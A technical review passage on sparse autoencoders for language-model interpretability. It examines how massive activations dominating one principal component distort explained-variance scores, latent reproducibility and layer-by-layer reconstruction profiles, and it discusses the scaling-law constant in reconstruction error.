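Sun and colleagues worked out the mechanism in most detail for Llama 2 7B. Its feed-forward blocks multiply two linear functions of their input together. In the blocks that write massive activations, the affected output dimensions behave roughly like

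$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{h})^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the normalised input, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant, and $\mathbf{s}$ is a direction that all the affected dimensions share. Most tokens have little of $\mathbf{s}$ in their input and get ordinary outputs. For the few tokens that align with $\mathbf{s}$, every affected dimension becomes huge at once, and always in the same proportions $\lambda_1 : \lambda_2 : \dots$. The massive part of each vector is therefore a multiple of one fixed direction, which is why it ends up in a single principal component.

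A component that appears on only a few tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens carry an extra component of length $A$ along a fixed direction, and the total variance of the activations is otherwise 1. This adds $p(1-p)A^2$ to the variance along that direction. With $p = 1\%$ and $A = 100$, it adds 99, so that direction accounts for at least 99% of the total variance.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a similar result for one text at a time, without subtracting the average activation. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the summed squared lengths of all the others. Some direction must then hold at least a share

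$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

of the total squared length, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The proof is short. The first vector's own direction captures all of $M$ and a share $\alpha$ of $R$, and the best direction can only do better.

They also tested the cause by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector is normally hundreds of times longer than the others. After the deletion, it stayed within twice their length, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

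Since massive activations often sit on the first token, PC1's share depends on how long the texts are. Delisle and Tan scored a publicly released SAE for Pythia 160M on texts of different lengths:

| Tokens per text | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 17.8% |

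Every row uses the same model and SAE. The SAE looks much worse on longer texts, even though it reconstructs the variance outside PC1 slightly better on them.

An SAE can't leave out PC1, because the model depends on it. Massive activations help create *attention sinks*, tokens that receive much of the model's attention whatever the text is about. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the overall average and measured the model's *cross-entropy loss*, the average negative log probability it assigns to the actual next token. The loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

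When PC1 was instead replaced with its average for the same token position, Llama's loss stayed at 2.60, so its PC1 carries almost no information beyond the token's position in the text. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44. Both models thus depend heavily on PC1, but in Llama at least, it carries very little information for its size.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

One latent that points along PC1 is enough to reproduce a token's PC1 value, but TopK training has no particular reason to find that solution. Two latents can do the job equally well. Take any direction $\mathbf{u}$ perpendicular to PC1 and let the latents point along

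$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

If both latents have activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $\mathbf{u}$ components cancel and their sum is exactly $a\mathbf{v}$. This works for any angle below 90 degrees and any choice of $\mathbf{u}$, so there are infinitely many solutions. TopK limits how many latents are active but does not penalize the size of their activations, so it does not favor any of these solutions.

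SAEs spread PC1 over dozens of latents, although one latent could have reproduced it. Delisle and Tan measured each latent's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine of the angle between them. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 partly aligned latents, with values from a few hundredths up to 0.6. Only five of the ten dictionaries had any latent above 0.6. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents had an alignment of at least 0.01.

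Because so many solutions are equally good, each training run finds a different one. *Cross-seed sharing* is the percentage of latents, in the whole dictionary or a chosen group, that have a match in a second SAE trained on the same data from another random start. Two latents match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cross-seed sharing was between 47% and 66% for whole dictionaries, but at most 2.6% for the partly aligned latents.

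This matters because researchers often choose which latents to study by setting each one to zero in the reconstruction and ranking them by how much the model's loss rises. This ranking puts the partly aligned latents at the top.

The two-latent example shows why. At $\theta = 80°$, deleting both latents removes the PC1 signal and leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Deleting only one leaves the other latent's $\mathbf{u}$ part uncancelled and gives a squared error of $8.3a^2$, so each latent looks far more important when deleted alone than the pair does when deleted together.

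In five of the ten models (GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythia models), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan also deleted only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to PC1, leaving the PC1 signal intact. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole latent, so most of the apparent importance came from breaking the cancellation.

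The effect depends partly on how one deletes a latent. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activations with other nonzero values it takes, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 latents were shared in GPT-2, but only 27.5% were in Pythia 1.4B.

A ranking full of such latents also has little practical use. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. The edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded latents with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking, the edits worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively.

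The two Gemma 2 models are the counterexample. Their top-50 sharing was 87% and 92%, compared with 58% for their whole dictionaries. Edits to Gemma 2 2B worked about 64% of the time with or without the exclusion. These models also have the lowest PC1 shares of the ten, which fits the explanation. Their explained variance still understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of three to five, so PC1 can distort the score even when it is too weak to distort the ranking.

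### Two repairs and the error they leave

If the problem is that TopK does not penalize large activations, adding a small penalty should help. In the example above, a single aligned latent needs an activation of $a$, while the pair at 80 degrees needs a total of $5.8a$. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the summed size of the activations to the TopK loss on GPT-2. Top-50 sharing rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

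With the penalty, the SAEs learned about 1,300 partly aligned latents, up from 65, rather than the single aligned latent the example suggests. Different runs also now mostly agreed on these latents. The penalty's strength needs careful tuning, since the same strength stopped nearly all the latents from activating in another GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of each training update.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had top-50 sharing of at least 95% in all eight models where Delisle and Tan compared SAE types. The L1 penalty shrinks activations, which worsens reconstruction, but it also prevents this problem. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU mostly behaved like TopK.

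For the other repair, Delisle and Tan subtracted each vector's PC1 component, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the component back to the output. Top-50 sharing in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved, most in Qwen, where the unexplained share fell from 33.0% to 21.8%. In the other models, the error fell by only 1% to 5% of its previous value. Qwen probably gained more because its autoencoder had been using latents to reconstruct PC1 throughout the text. On ordinary tokens, 27 of its 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B.

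Neither repair removes most of the error. The standard SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and removing PC1 first still left 11% to 28%. With the activation penalty, GPT-2's SAE left 13.9% unexplained. So outside Qwen, massive activations mainly hide the error and cause little of it.

SAEs still explained more variance than a simple alternative with the same budget, which kept each token's 64 largest principal components outside PC1 and left between 21% and 64% of the variance unexplained. Removing PC1 did not make whole dictionaries consistently more reproducible, so the wider disagreement between runs has other causes.

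### Normalisation and token filtering in released dictionaries

Most researchers use SAEs that somebody else has trained. Delisle and Tan compared the total error with the error outside PC1 in several public collections: Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 from Google, Llama Scope, Qwen Scope, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. The error outside PC1 was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs. It was 2.1 times the total in Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times in Qwen Scope when they scored every token.

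These differences come partly from how each group prepares its data. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation vector to the same length, so a token with massive activations counts no more than any other. The ratio for one of these dictionaries is 1.03 on the rescaled vectors and 10.9 on the original ones.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder normalisation, dividing all of a layer's vectors by one fixed number so that training settings transfer more easily between layers. This scales every direction equally, so PC1's share of the variance stays the same. The paper's scores also exclude special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Delisle and Tan excluded these tokens too, and a ratio of 2.1 means that PC1 still held about half of the remaining variance in the model they tested, Gemma 3 1B.

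Qwen Scope's developers removed activations with extreme norms (lengths) before training but did not publish their cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried several. The results here are for SAEs with 50 active latents on Qwen3 8B:

| Layer | Tokens scored | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | All | 77.5% | 2,077% |
| 18 | Without the 0.8% with extreme norms | 67.1% | 33.7% |
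| 30 | All | 92.6% | 29.5% |
| 30 | Without the 0.8% with extreme norms | 71.6% | 30.8% |

The 2,077% means that at layer 18 the SAE's errors on the extreme tokens, which it never saw in training, are about 20 times as large as all the variance outside PC1. At layer 30 the filter barely changes the error outside PC1 but cuts explained variance by 21 percentage points. That drop depends on the cutoff. Cutoffs of ten and twenty times the median norm both sound reasonable, but the first removes the extreme tokens from layer 30 and gives an explained variance of about 72%, while the second removes none and gives about 93%.

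Dropping the first token of each text is a simpler filter, but it does not work for every model. It reduces PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia 1.4B the share only falls from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen 2.5 7B it stays above 99%, because other tokens have massive activations too. A published explained-variance figure therefore means little without the text length, the normalisation and the list of excluded tokens.

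Filtering high-norm tokens out of an SAE's training data can also raise the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the model's own activations. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 without those tokens and then inserted its reconstructions at every token. The model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE.

### The model's own loss as a measure

The main alternative to explained variance is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. This tests whether the SAE has kept the information the model uses, regardless of how much variance that information accounts for. McDougall and colleagues report both this and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), because FVU doesn't measure how an error affects the rest of the model. They found that SAEs on the residual stream raise the loss more than SAEs on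 the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks, even though their FVU is about the same. This is probably because all later layers depend on the residual stream, while a block's output is only one contribution to it.

Explained variance and the increase in loss can rank SAEs very differently. Among the nine models that Delisle and Tan scored both ways, the Gemma 2 9B SAE had the lowest explained variance (93.3%) but raised the loss the least, by 0.080. The Qwen SAE had the highest explained variance and raised the loss by 0.115. The error outside PC1 did not reliably predict the increase in loss either, since it was smallest in Pythia 70M, where the loss rose by 0.176. The comparison is rough because these are different models, and some may tolerate errors better than others.

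Loss can also hide missing features because it is an average over ordinary text. If an SAE misses a feature that appears on one token in a million, the loss will barely change, even if that feature is the one a researcher cares about.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of the disagreement by comparing two kinds of SAE on the same models. Because the residual stream carries information forward, they fitted a linear map, plus a constant, to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. They then trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map failed to predict. They rebuild the later activations by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the SAE's output.

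In an experiment that replaced four layers of Pythia 1.4B at once, residualised SAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, while ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2%. Yet when every SAE received the model's original activations, the residualised SAEs kept the loss closer to the original model's at every setting. With 320 active latents, the loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the untouched model.

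In a harder test, each SAE receives activations that the earlier replacements have already altered. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when few latents were active, and residualised SAEs did better with 160 or more. On Gemma 2 9B with 160 active latents, residualised SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 and ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on which layers Poduval and colleagues replaced.

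Some of this improvement in loss may come from using more active latents. A residualised SAE's reconstruction of the fourth layer builds on its reconstructions of the first three, so it can use up to four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE at that layer. This makes its lower explained variance more surprising. Ordinary SAEs also usually did better on Pythia in a test of removing misleading cues from a classifier.

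*Whitening* deals with unequal variance more directly. It rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance, which removes the advantage of PC1 and other high-variance components. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested this on middle layers of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows averages over the paper's settings. The loss score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and probing accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on simple yes-or-no tasks when it can use only one latent.

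| SAE type | Variance explained | Loss score | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.3% | 0.980 | 75.7% |
| ReLU, whitened | 77.2% | 0.954 | 81.2% |
| TopK | 83.7% | 0.990 | 75.4% |
| TopK, whitened | 79.4% | 0.968 | 80.9% |

Here explained variance and the loss are both worse for the SAEs whose single latents are most useful. On two tests of deleting specific information, whitening also made ReLU SAEs much better but made no significant difference to TopK SAEs.

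Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening worsens reconstruction because it gives equal importance to every direction, including some that may be noise. But they describe undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. High-variance directions should therefore have kept their extra weight in that part of the loss, which fits poorly with this explanation.

Delisle and Tan also tried whitening on models with a much more dominant PC1. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it made the total error 2.4 times as large but cut the error outside PC1 by 39% and lowered the model's loss from 2.50 to 2.46. Anyone choosing between the two SAEs by explained variance would have picked the worse one. In GPT-2, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by only 2%, and the loss rose slightly, from 4.11 to 4.14.

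## How reconstruction changes from early to late layers

SAEs usually score best in a model's first layers. How far the scores fall after that, and whether they recover, depends on the model and the measurement. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) provides an early profile of a whole model. Bloom trained 12 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, each with about 25,000 latents and the same L1 coefficient. The unmodified model's loss is about 3.3.

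| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Loss with the SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 19 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 |

The decline is gradual. No layer scores more than 1.2 percentage points below the one before it, and the last layer scores 2.2 points higher than its predecessor.

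Between layers 4 and 9, explained variance falls by almost four points while the loss barely moves. At layer 11 explained variance recovers, but the loss is at its worst. The comparison is imperfect because an error at layer 4 passes through more of the model than an error at layer 9. Still, lower explained variance at a deeper layer doesn't necessarily mean more damage to the model's predictions.

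### Evidence from larger models

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum et al. (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at several sparsity settings. They plotted fidelity against L0 for layers spaced evenly through both models, and describe the results as consistent, with smooth variation from layer to layer. This is good evidence against a general collapse in deep layers, because the curves cover a range of sparsity levels, while any single setting may suit some layers better than others.

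The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven models, with either 50 or 100 active latents. A comparison of reconstruction across layers using these SAEs would have to exclude the extreme-norm activations that the team removed before training. These activations were most common in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially on the first token of a text.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports notably lower explained variance at intermediate layers of Qwen3 4B, in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks rather than in the residual stream. It suggests that the features there are more complex and entangled, but this is a guess without a direct test. A block's output contains only what that block adds, so the lower explained variance can't come from content accumulating in the residual stream.

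### A small clinical model, layer by layer

The most detailed recent profile of reconstruction across layers comes from a model of medical records. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied FlatASCEND, a transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's history. Each token is an event, such as a high troponin result or a prescription for warfarin. The model is tiny, with 14.5 million parameters, eight layers, 384 numbers per activation vector and 220 to 239 event types in the versions discussed here. Its profile may not carry over to a language model hundreds or thousands of times larger.

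Sainsbury and colleagues trained a TopK SAE at each of ten points in the model, from layer 0 (the input) to layer 9 (the output of the final normalisation). Each SAE had 3,072 latents, 16 of them active. They trained separate SAEs for two datasets, INSPECT (outpatient records) and MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records).

| Layer | Variance explained, INSPECT | Variance explained, MIMIC-IV | Latents found in all three runs, INSPECT |
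|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 91.9% | 24.1% |
| 6 | 84.8% | 89.5% | 21.0% |
| 8 | 85.7% | 88.6% | not reported |
| 9 | 86.0% | 88.4% | 19.8% |

In INSPECT, the score falls by 15.2 points to its lowest value at layer 6, then recovers by 1.2. In MIMIC-IV, the score falls at every step. Sainsbury and colleagues describe both curves as U-shaped with their lowest point at layer 6, but the INSPECT curve is very lopsided and the MIMIC-IV curve has no trough.

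The latents also become less specific. On INSPECT, the average latent activates on 2.9 event types at the input and 29.9 (about 14% of the vocabulary) at layer 6. The share of latents that activate on only one type falls from 45.7% to 0.5%. The deeper latents still carry meaning. At layer 6, 92.2% of them have more than half of their activations within one clinical category, although categories like "laboratory test" are very broad. In the MIMIC-IV dictionary, the best single predictor of death was a layer-6 latent that responds to high troponin (a sign of heart damage), high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement.

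Sainsbury and colleagues trained three SAEs from different random starts and found that most latents did not recur across them. They paired the latents one to one and counted those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every comparison. At layer 6, only 21% passed. This test is stricter than Delisle and Tan's measure of cross-seed sharing, which lets several latents match the same partner, so the percentages aren't comparable. Within this model, though, reproducibility keeps falling after explained variance starts to recover.

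Sainsbury and colleagues tested what the latents preserve by training linear classifiers to predict death from each patient's average latent activations at layer 6. They compared these with classifiers that used either the average activation vector or only event counts. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Records used | SAE latents | Activation vectors | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
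| eICU (a third dataset), first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The activation vectors did best every time, and on two of the three datasets the latents did worse than counting events. The INSPECT result is based on only 41 deaths. With complete records, the order reversed, and the latents scored 0.929 on INSPECT against 0.811 for the activation vectors. But complete records include events such as comfort-care orders, which can reveal the outcome.

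On complete records, however, a linear regression on the activation vectors explained 67.3% of the variance in length of stay, while one on the latents explained 13.3%. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that SAEs keep discrete events and discard the small, distributed activations that encode continuous quantities. Yet with 128 active latents instead of 16, the regression did even worse. Its $R^2$ was −0.152, so predicting the average for everyone would have been better.

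Overfitting to 3,072 inputs seems a more likely explanation for that last result than lost information. The decoder is linear, so a linear regression on the average latents can make any prediction that a linear regression on the average reconstruction can, and more active latents should improve the reconstruction. The length-of-stay results are therefore weak evidence about what the SAE's reconstruction leaves out.

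### How a score can fall while reconstruction stays the same

A falling profile can also be an artefact of PC1. In Pythia 1.4B, PC1 holds about 96% of the variance in the middle of the model and, as Delisle and Tan report, much less at the final layer. For illustration, let its share be 94% at layer 12 and 11% at the last layer. Suppose that the SAEs at both layers reproduce PC1 exactly and miss 20% of everything else. Their scores are then

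$$1 - 0.06 \times 0.20 = 98.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.89 \times 0.20 = 82.2\%$$

Explained variance has dropped by 16.6 points, although both SAEs reconstruct the variance outside PC1 equally well. Even if the last layer's SAE missed only 10% of that variance, half as much as the layer-12 SAE misses, it would score 91.1%, still well below the layer-12 SAE.

Massive activations appear early and vanish in the last few blocks, so this artefact should make scores jump early, stay high through the middle layers and drop abruptly near the output. A reader could easily mistake that drop for a collapse in reconstruction quality.

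Bloom's profile has a different shape, but PC1 still makes it hard to interpret. In Delisle and Tan's data, only about 3% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2 lies outside PC1, while Bloom's SAE at layer 6 leaves 6.1% of the variance unexplained. Either that SAE also misses part of PC1, which an L1 penalty could cause by shrinking activations, or Bloom's data and scoring give massive activations less weight. We can't tell from the table which is true, so we don't know how much of the decline lies outside PC1.

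The formula for explained variance can create a similar problem. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs on all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with about 50 active latents, which would suit a comparison across depth. But they divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector, without subtracting the average vector first. If $V$ is the variance and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average vector, the unexplained share over a whole dataset becomes

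$$\text{FVU} \times \frac{V}{V + \|\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

When the average vector accounts for half of the activations' total squared length, a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 20% equals an error of 10% of that total. If the average vector's share changes from layer to layer, the error as a percentage of the total changes too, even when the FVU stays the same.

### Possible causes of a real decline

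Some of the decline is probably real, and the clearest reason is that the first layers are unusually easy to reconstruct. FlatASCEND encodes position inside its attention layers rather than adding it to the activation vectors, so at the input an event's vector depends mostly on its type. With about 220 types and 3,072 latents, an SAE can memorise them, so a perfect score there isn't evidence that it can find features.

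Attention then brings in information from earlier events, so the same type of event can have a different vector each time it occurs. This fits the timing of the decline on INSPECT, where explained variance falls by 10.9 points in the first three layers and by only 4.3 in the next three.

Deeper layers may also hold more content at once, so a fixed number of active latents covers less of it. Sainsbury and colleagues varied both the number of active latents and the width of the dictionary at layer 6 on INSPECT:

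| Latents in the dictionary | 8 active | 16 active | 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 66.9% | 84.2% | 93.2% |
| 3,072 | 67.1% | 84.8% | 93.9% |
| 6,144 | 67.2% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Quadrupling the width raises explained variance by about one percentage point at most, while doubling the active latents from 16 to 32 raises it by nine. With 32 active latents, the standard-width SAE at layer 6 explains more variance than the layer-2 SAE does with 16 (92.7%). So the trough on INSPECT mostly occurs because 16 active latents are ample for early layers but limit reconstruction in later ones. As with the Gemma 2 2B benchmark, the sweep can't show whether the extra latents capture sparse features or a dense signal.

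Width probably matters more in language models, which have far more to represent than 220 event types. He et al. and Lieberum et al. both found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0. A fixed width could therefore limit reconstruction in deeper layers if they contain more distinct features, but neither result shows that they do.

McDougall and colleagues have some evidence about how many latents each layer needs. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained models that span several layers of Gemma 3 and can divide their active latents unevenly among those layers. The number of active latents per layer rose through the network and dropped near the end.

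We'd expect the rise if later layers hold more content. The drop is harder to interpret. In these models, a latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the ones after it. A latent near the end has few layers left to reconstruct, so it reduces the total error less, which weakens the training incentive to activate it.

### Longer vectors and a fixed penalty

Activation vectors also get longer with depth. Lieberum and colleagues note that their lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer. This matters for SAEs with an L1 penalty. If every vector becomes $c$ times as long, and the latent activations grow to match, the loss becomes

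$$c^2\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda c\|\mathbf{z}\|_1 = c^2\left(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right)$$

The common factor $c^2$ doesn't affect which solution is best, so the SAE behaves as if the L1 coefficient had been divided by $c$. The same coefficient can therefore enforce strong sparsity at layer 1 but only weak sparsity at layer 10.

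Bloom credits Georg Lang with pointing this out after seeing the GPT-2 results. It probably explains part of the rise in L0 from 12 to 71, so the rise alone is poor evidence that later layers contain more features.

Norm growth can't be the cause of the fall in explained variance up to layer 10, because it weakens the sparsity penalty, which should improve reconstruction. With equally strict sparsity at every layer, the fall would probably have been steeper.

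TopK SAEs mostly avoid this problem because they keep the same number of latents however long the vectors are. Lieberum and colleagues use a penalty, so they rescale each layer's vectors to the same average squared length before training.

### The last layer is different

By the end of the model, the residual stream has to hold a prediction of the next token. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) therefore expected the last layer's vectors to have a significantly different structure, and left that layer out of their comparison of single-layer SAEs in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. The final layers can also contain more latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

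In GPT-2, the SAE at layer 11, the last layer, explained more variance than the one at layer 9 while using 12 fewer active latents per token. A weaker sparsity penalty can't explain this, because it would have increased the number of active latents. The vectors at layer 11 may be easier to compress. The high loss at layer 11 can be consistent with better reconstruction, because no later layer can correct an error before the model turns the vector into a prediction.

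The last layer also seems unusual in Llama 3.1 8B. He et al. applied SAEs trained on the base model to the version fine-tuned for conversation. The SAEs transferred well at every layer except the last, where the model's loss or the SAE's L0 became noticeably worse.

Part of FlatASCEND's apparent recovery at the end comes from a change in what the SAE reconstructs. Layer 9 is layer 8 after a final normalisation, so the last 0.3 points of the INSPECT recovery come from comparing differently scaled vectors. The normalisation doesn't affect the 0.9-point rise between layers 6 and 8.

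### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. If deep layers used entirely different directions from shallow ones, this shared dictionary should reconstruct them poorly. Most of the models they studied were Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per residual stream dimension and activated 32 latents for each token at each layer.

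Excluding the last layer, the shared SAE reconstructed each layer of the three smallest Pythia models about as well as an SAE trained on that layer alone. So these layers can share one dictionary instead of each needing a separate one of the same size. The same latents may be useful throughout the model, or a large dictionary may have room for a different set at each layer.

Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across layers. They treated the layer number as a random variable, weighted by how strongly the latent was active at each layer, and divided its variance by the variance for all latents together. A latent active at only one layer scores 0%, and one with the same distribution over layers as the whole dictionary scores 100%.

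Over ten million tokens, the average was between 54% and 88%, and it mostly rose with model size. The same latents are therefore active at quite different depths. On any single token, however, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's overall variance. A latent might be active at layer 3 for one word and at layer 15 for another, but rarely at both for the same word.

Lawson and colleagues conclude that latents are mostly active at a single layer for a given token, but the percentages are also consistent with latents that stay active for several layers. In a 24-layer model, suppose a latent's overall variance is 70% of what it would be if the latent used all layers evenly. If it is equally active at three neighbouring layers on one token, it scores about 2%, and at six neighbouring layers about 9%. The percentages do rule out latents that stay active from the first layer to the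 last.

This is still surprising, because the residual stream carries information forward until something cancels it. Perhaps the information stays but its direction changes from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the *tuned lens*, a learned linear map with a constant offset that converts each layer's vectors to the last layer's coordinates. Latents then stayed active across slightly more layers on a single token, but their spread over many tokens fell to about 40%. A linear change of coordinates doesn't explain most of the pattern.

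Competition among latents for the 32 active slots could be part of the explanation. A feature might persist at the same strength while later layers add stronger ones, until its latent no longer makes the top 32. The feature would then move from the reconstruction into the error even though the model still represents it. Training the same SAE with more active slots at deeper layers would test this, since latents displaced by competition should then stay active through more layers.

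### What a fair comparison needs

The word "collapse" should be reserved for a sharp drop between neighbouring layers that remains after PC1 has been separated out and L0 matched. None of the profiles above shows one. To establish a collapse, or even a gradual decline that isn't partly an artefact, a study would need to control for several things:

- Each layer needs SAEs at several values of L0 and at more than one width. One setting for all layers confuses the difficulty of a layer with the size of the budget.
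- The score should subtract the average vector, report the error outside PC1 separately and come with the increase in the model's loss.
- If training uses a sparsity penalty, the vectors at each layer should have the same average squared length.
- Every layer should use the same texts, text lengths and excluded tokens. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error rises rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens of a text.
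- The residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs need separate profiles, and a vector taken after the final normalisation shouldn't count as one more layer.

Training SAEs with several random seeds per layer would also help. The recovery on INSPECT is only 1.2 points, and without repeated runs it's hard to tell whether a difference that small comes from the model or from the training of one SAE.

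## What the reconstruction error contains

Even a very wide dictionary leaves an error large enough to worsen the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues inserted their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Whether a still wider dictionary would help depends on what the error contains. It could be sparse features that the SAE has not yet learned, dense signals that no dictionary can reproduce with only a few active latents, or inaccuracies introduced by the encoder.

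### The constant in the scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and looked for a formula that predicts the fraction of variance unexplained. For $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, the best fit had the form

$$L(n, k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary widens. The second term, $B(k)$, does not depend on the width at all. Their fit gives $\alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$ and $B(k) = 0.267\,k^{-0.085}$, which leads to these errors:

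| Active latents | 131,072 latents in total | 16.8 million latents in total | Constant $B(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 41.9% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| 64 | 37.4% | 26.1% | 18.8% |
| 128 | 33.6% | 23.1% | 17.7% |

With 128 active latents, making the dictionary 128 times wider removes less than a third of the error, and the constant makes up three-quarters of the remaining error. Activating more latents lowers the constant, but only slowly.

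The constant surprised Gao and colleagues because it can't be a true limit. A dictionary with a latent near every possible activation vector could reconstruct each one with a single active latent. They kept the constant because the formula fitted much worse without it.

Their tentative explanation is that activation vectors mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured component resembles random noise. To see how well SAEs reconstruct such noise, they trained SAEs with 32 active latents on 768-dimensional Gaussian data. The error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with roughly $n^{-0.26}$ for activation vectors of similar dimension from GPT-2 Small.

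Suppose that, at some width, an SAE's error consists of 20% of the variance from structured components and 15% from noise. With those two exponents, a dictionary 1,000 times wider would reduce the structured part to 3.3% but the noise only to 11.4%. Over any range of widths that researchers can afford, the noise would look like a constant. (The 100-dimensional Gaussian signal discussed earlier resists wider dictionaries in the same way.)

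A dense signal could produce the constant, but this experiment doesn't show that one does. A long tail of very rare features could also flatten the curve, if even the widest dictionaries had no latents for them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, still treats the constant's origin as unresolved, and warns that researchers use "SAE dark matter" for several different measures of what SAEs leave out.

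### Curvature as a rival explanation

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at one layer of one model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) extended it to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 publicly released SAEs. Five-sixths of the way through these models, the exponent for 50 active latents was within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4.

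The constant was harder to check because most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and two points are not enough to distinguish a slow power law from a faster one that levels off. Only six layers had enough widths to estimate a constant. Within each model, the constant was higher at layers where the activation vectors had a higher *intrinsic dimension* (the number of directions in which they vary locally) and lay on more curved shapes.

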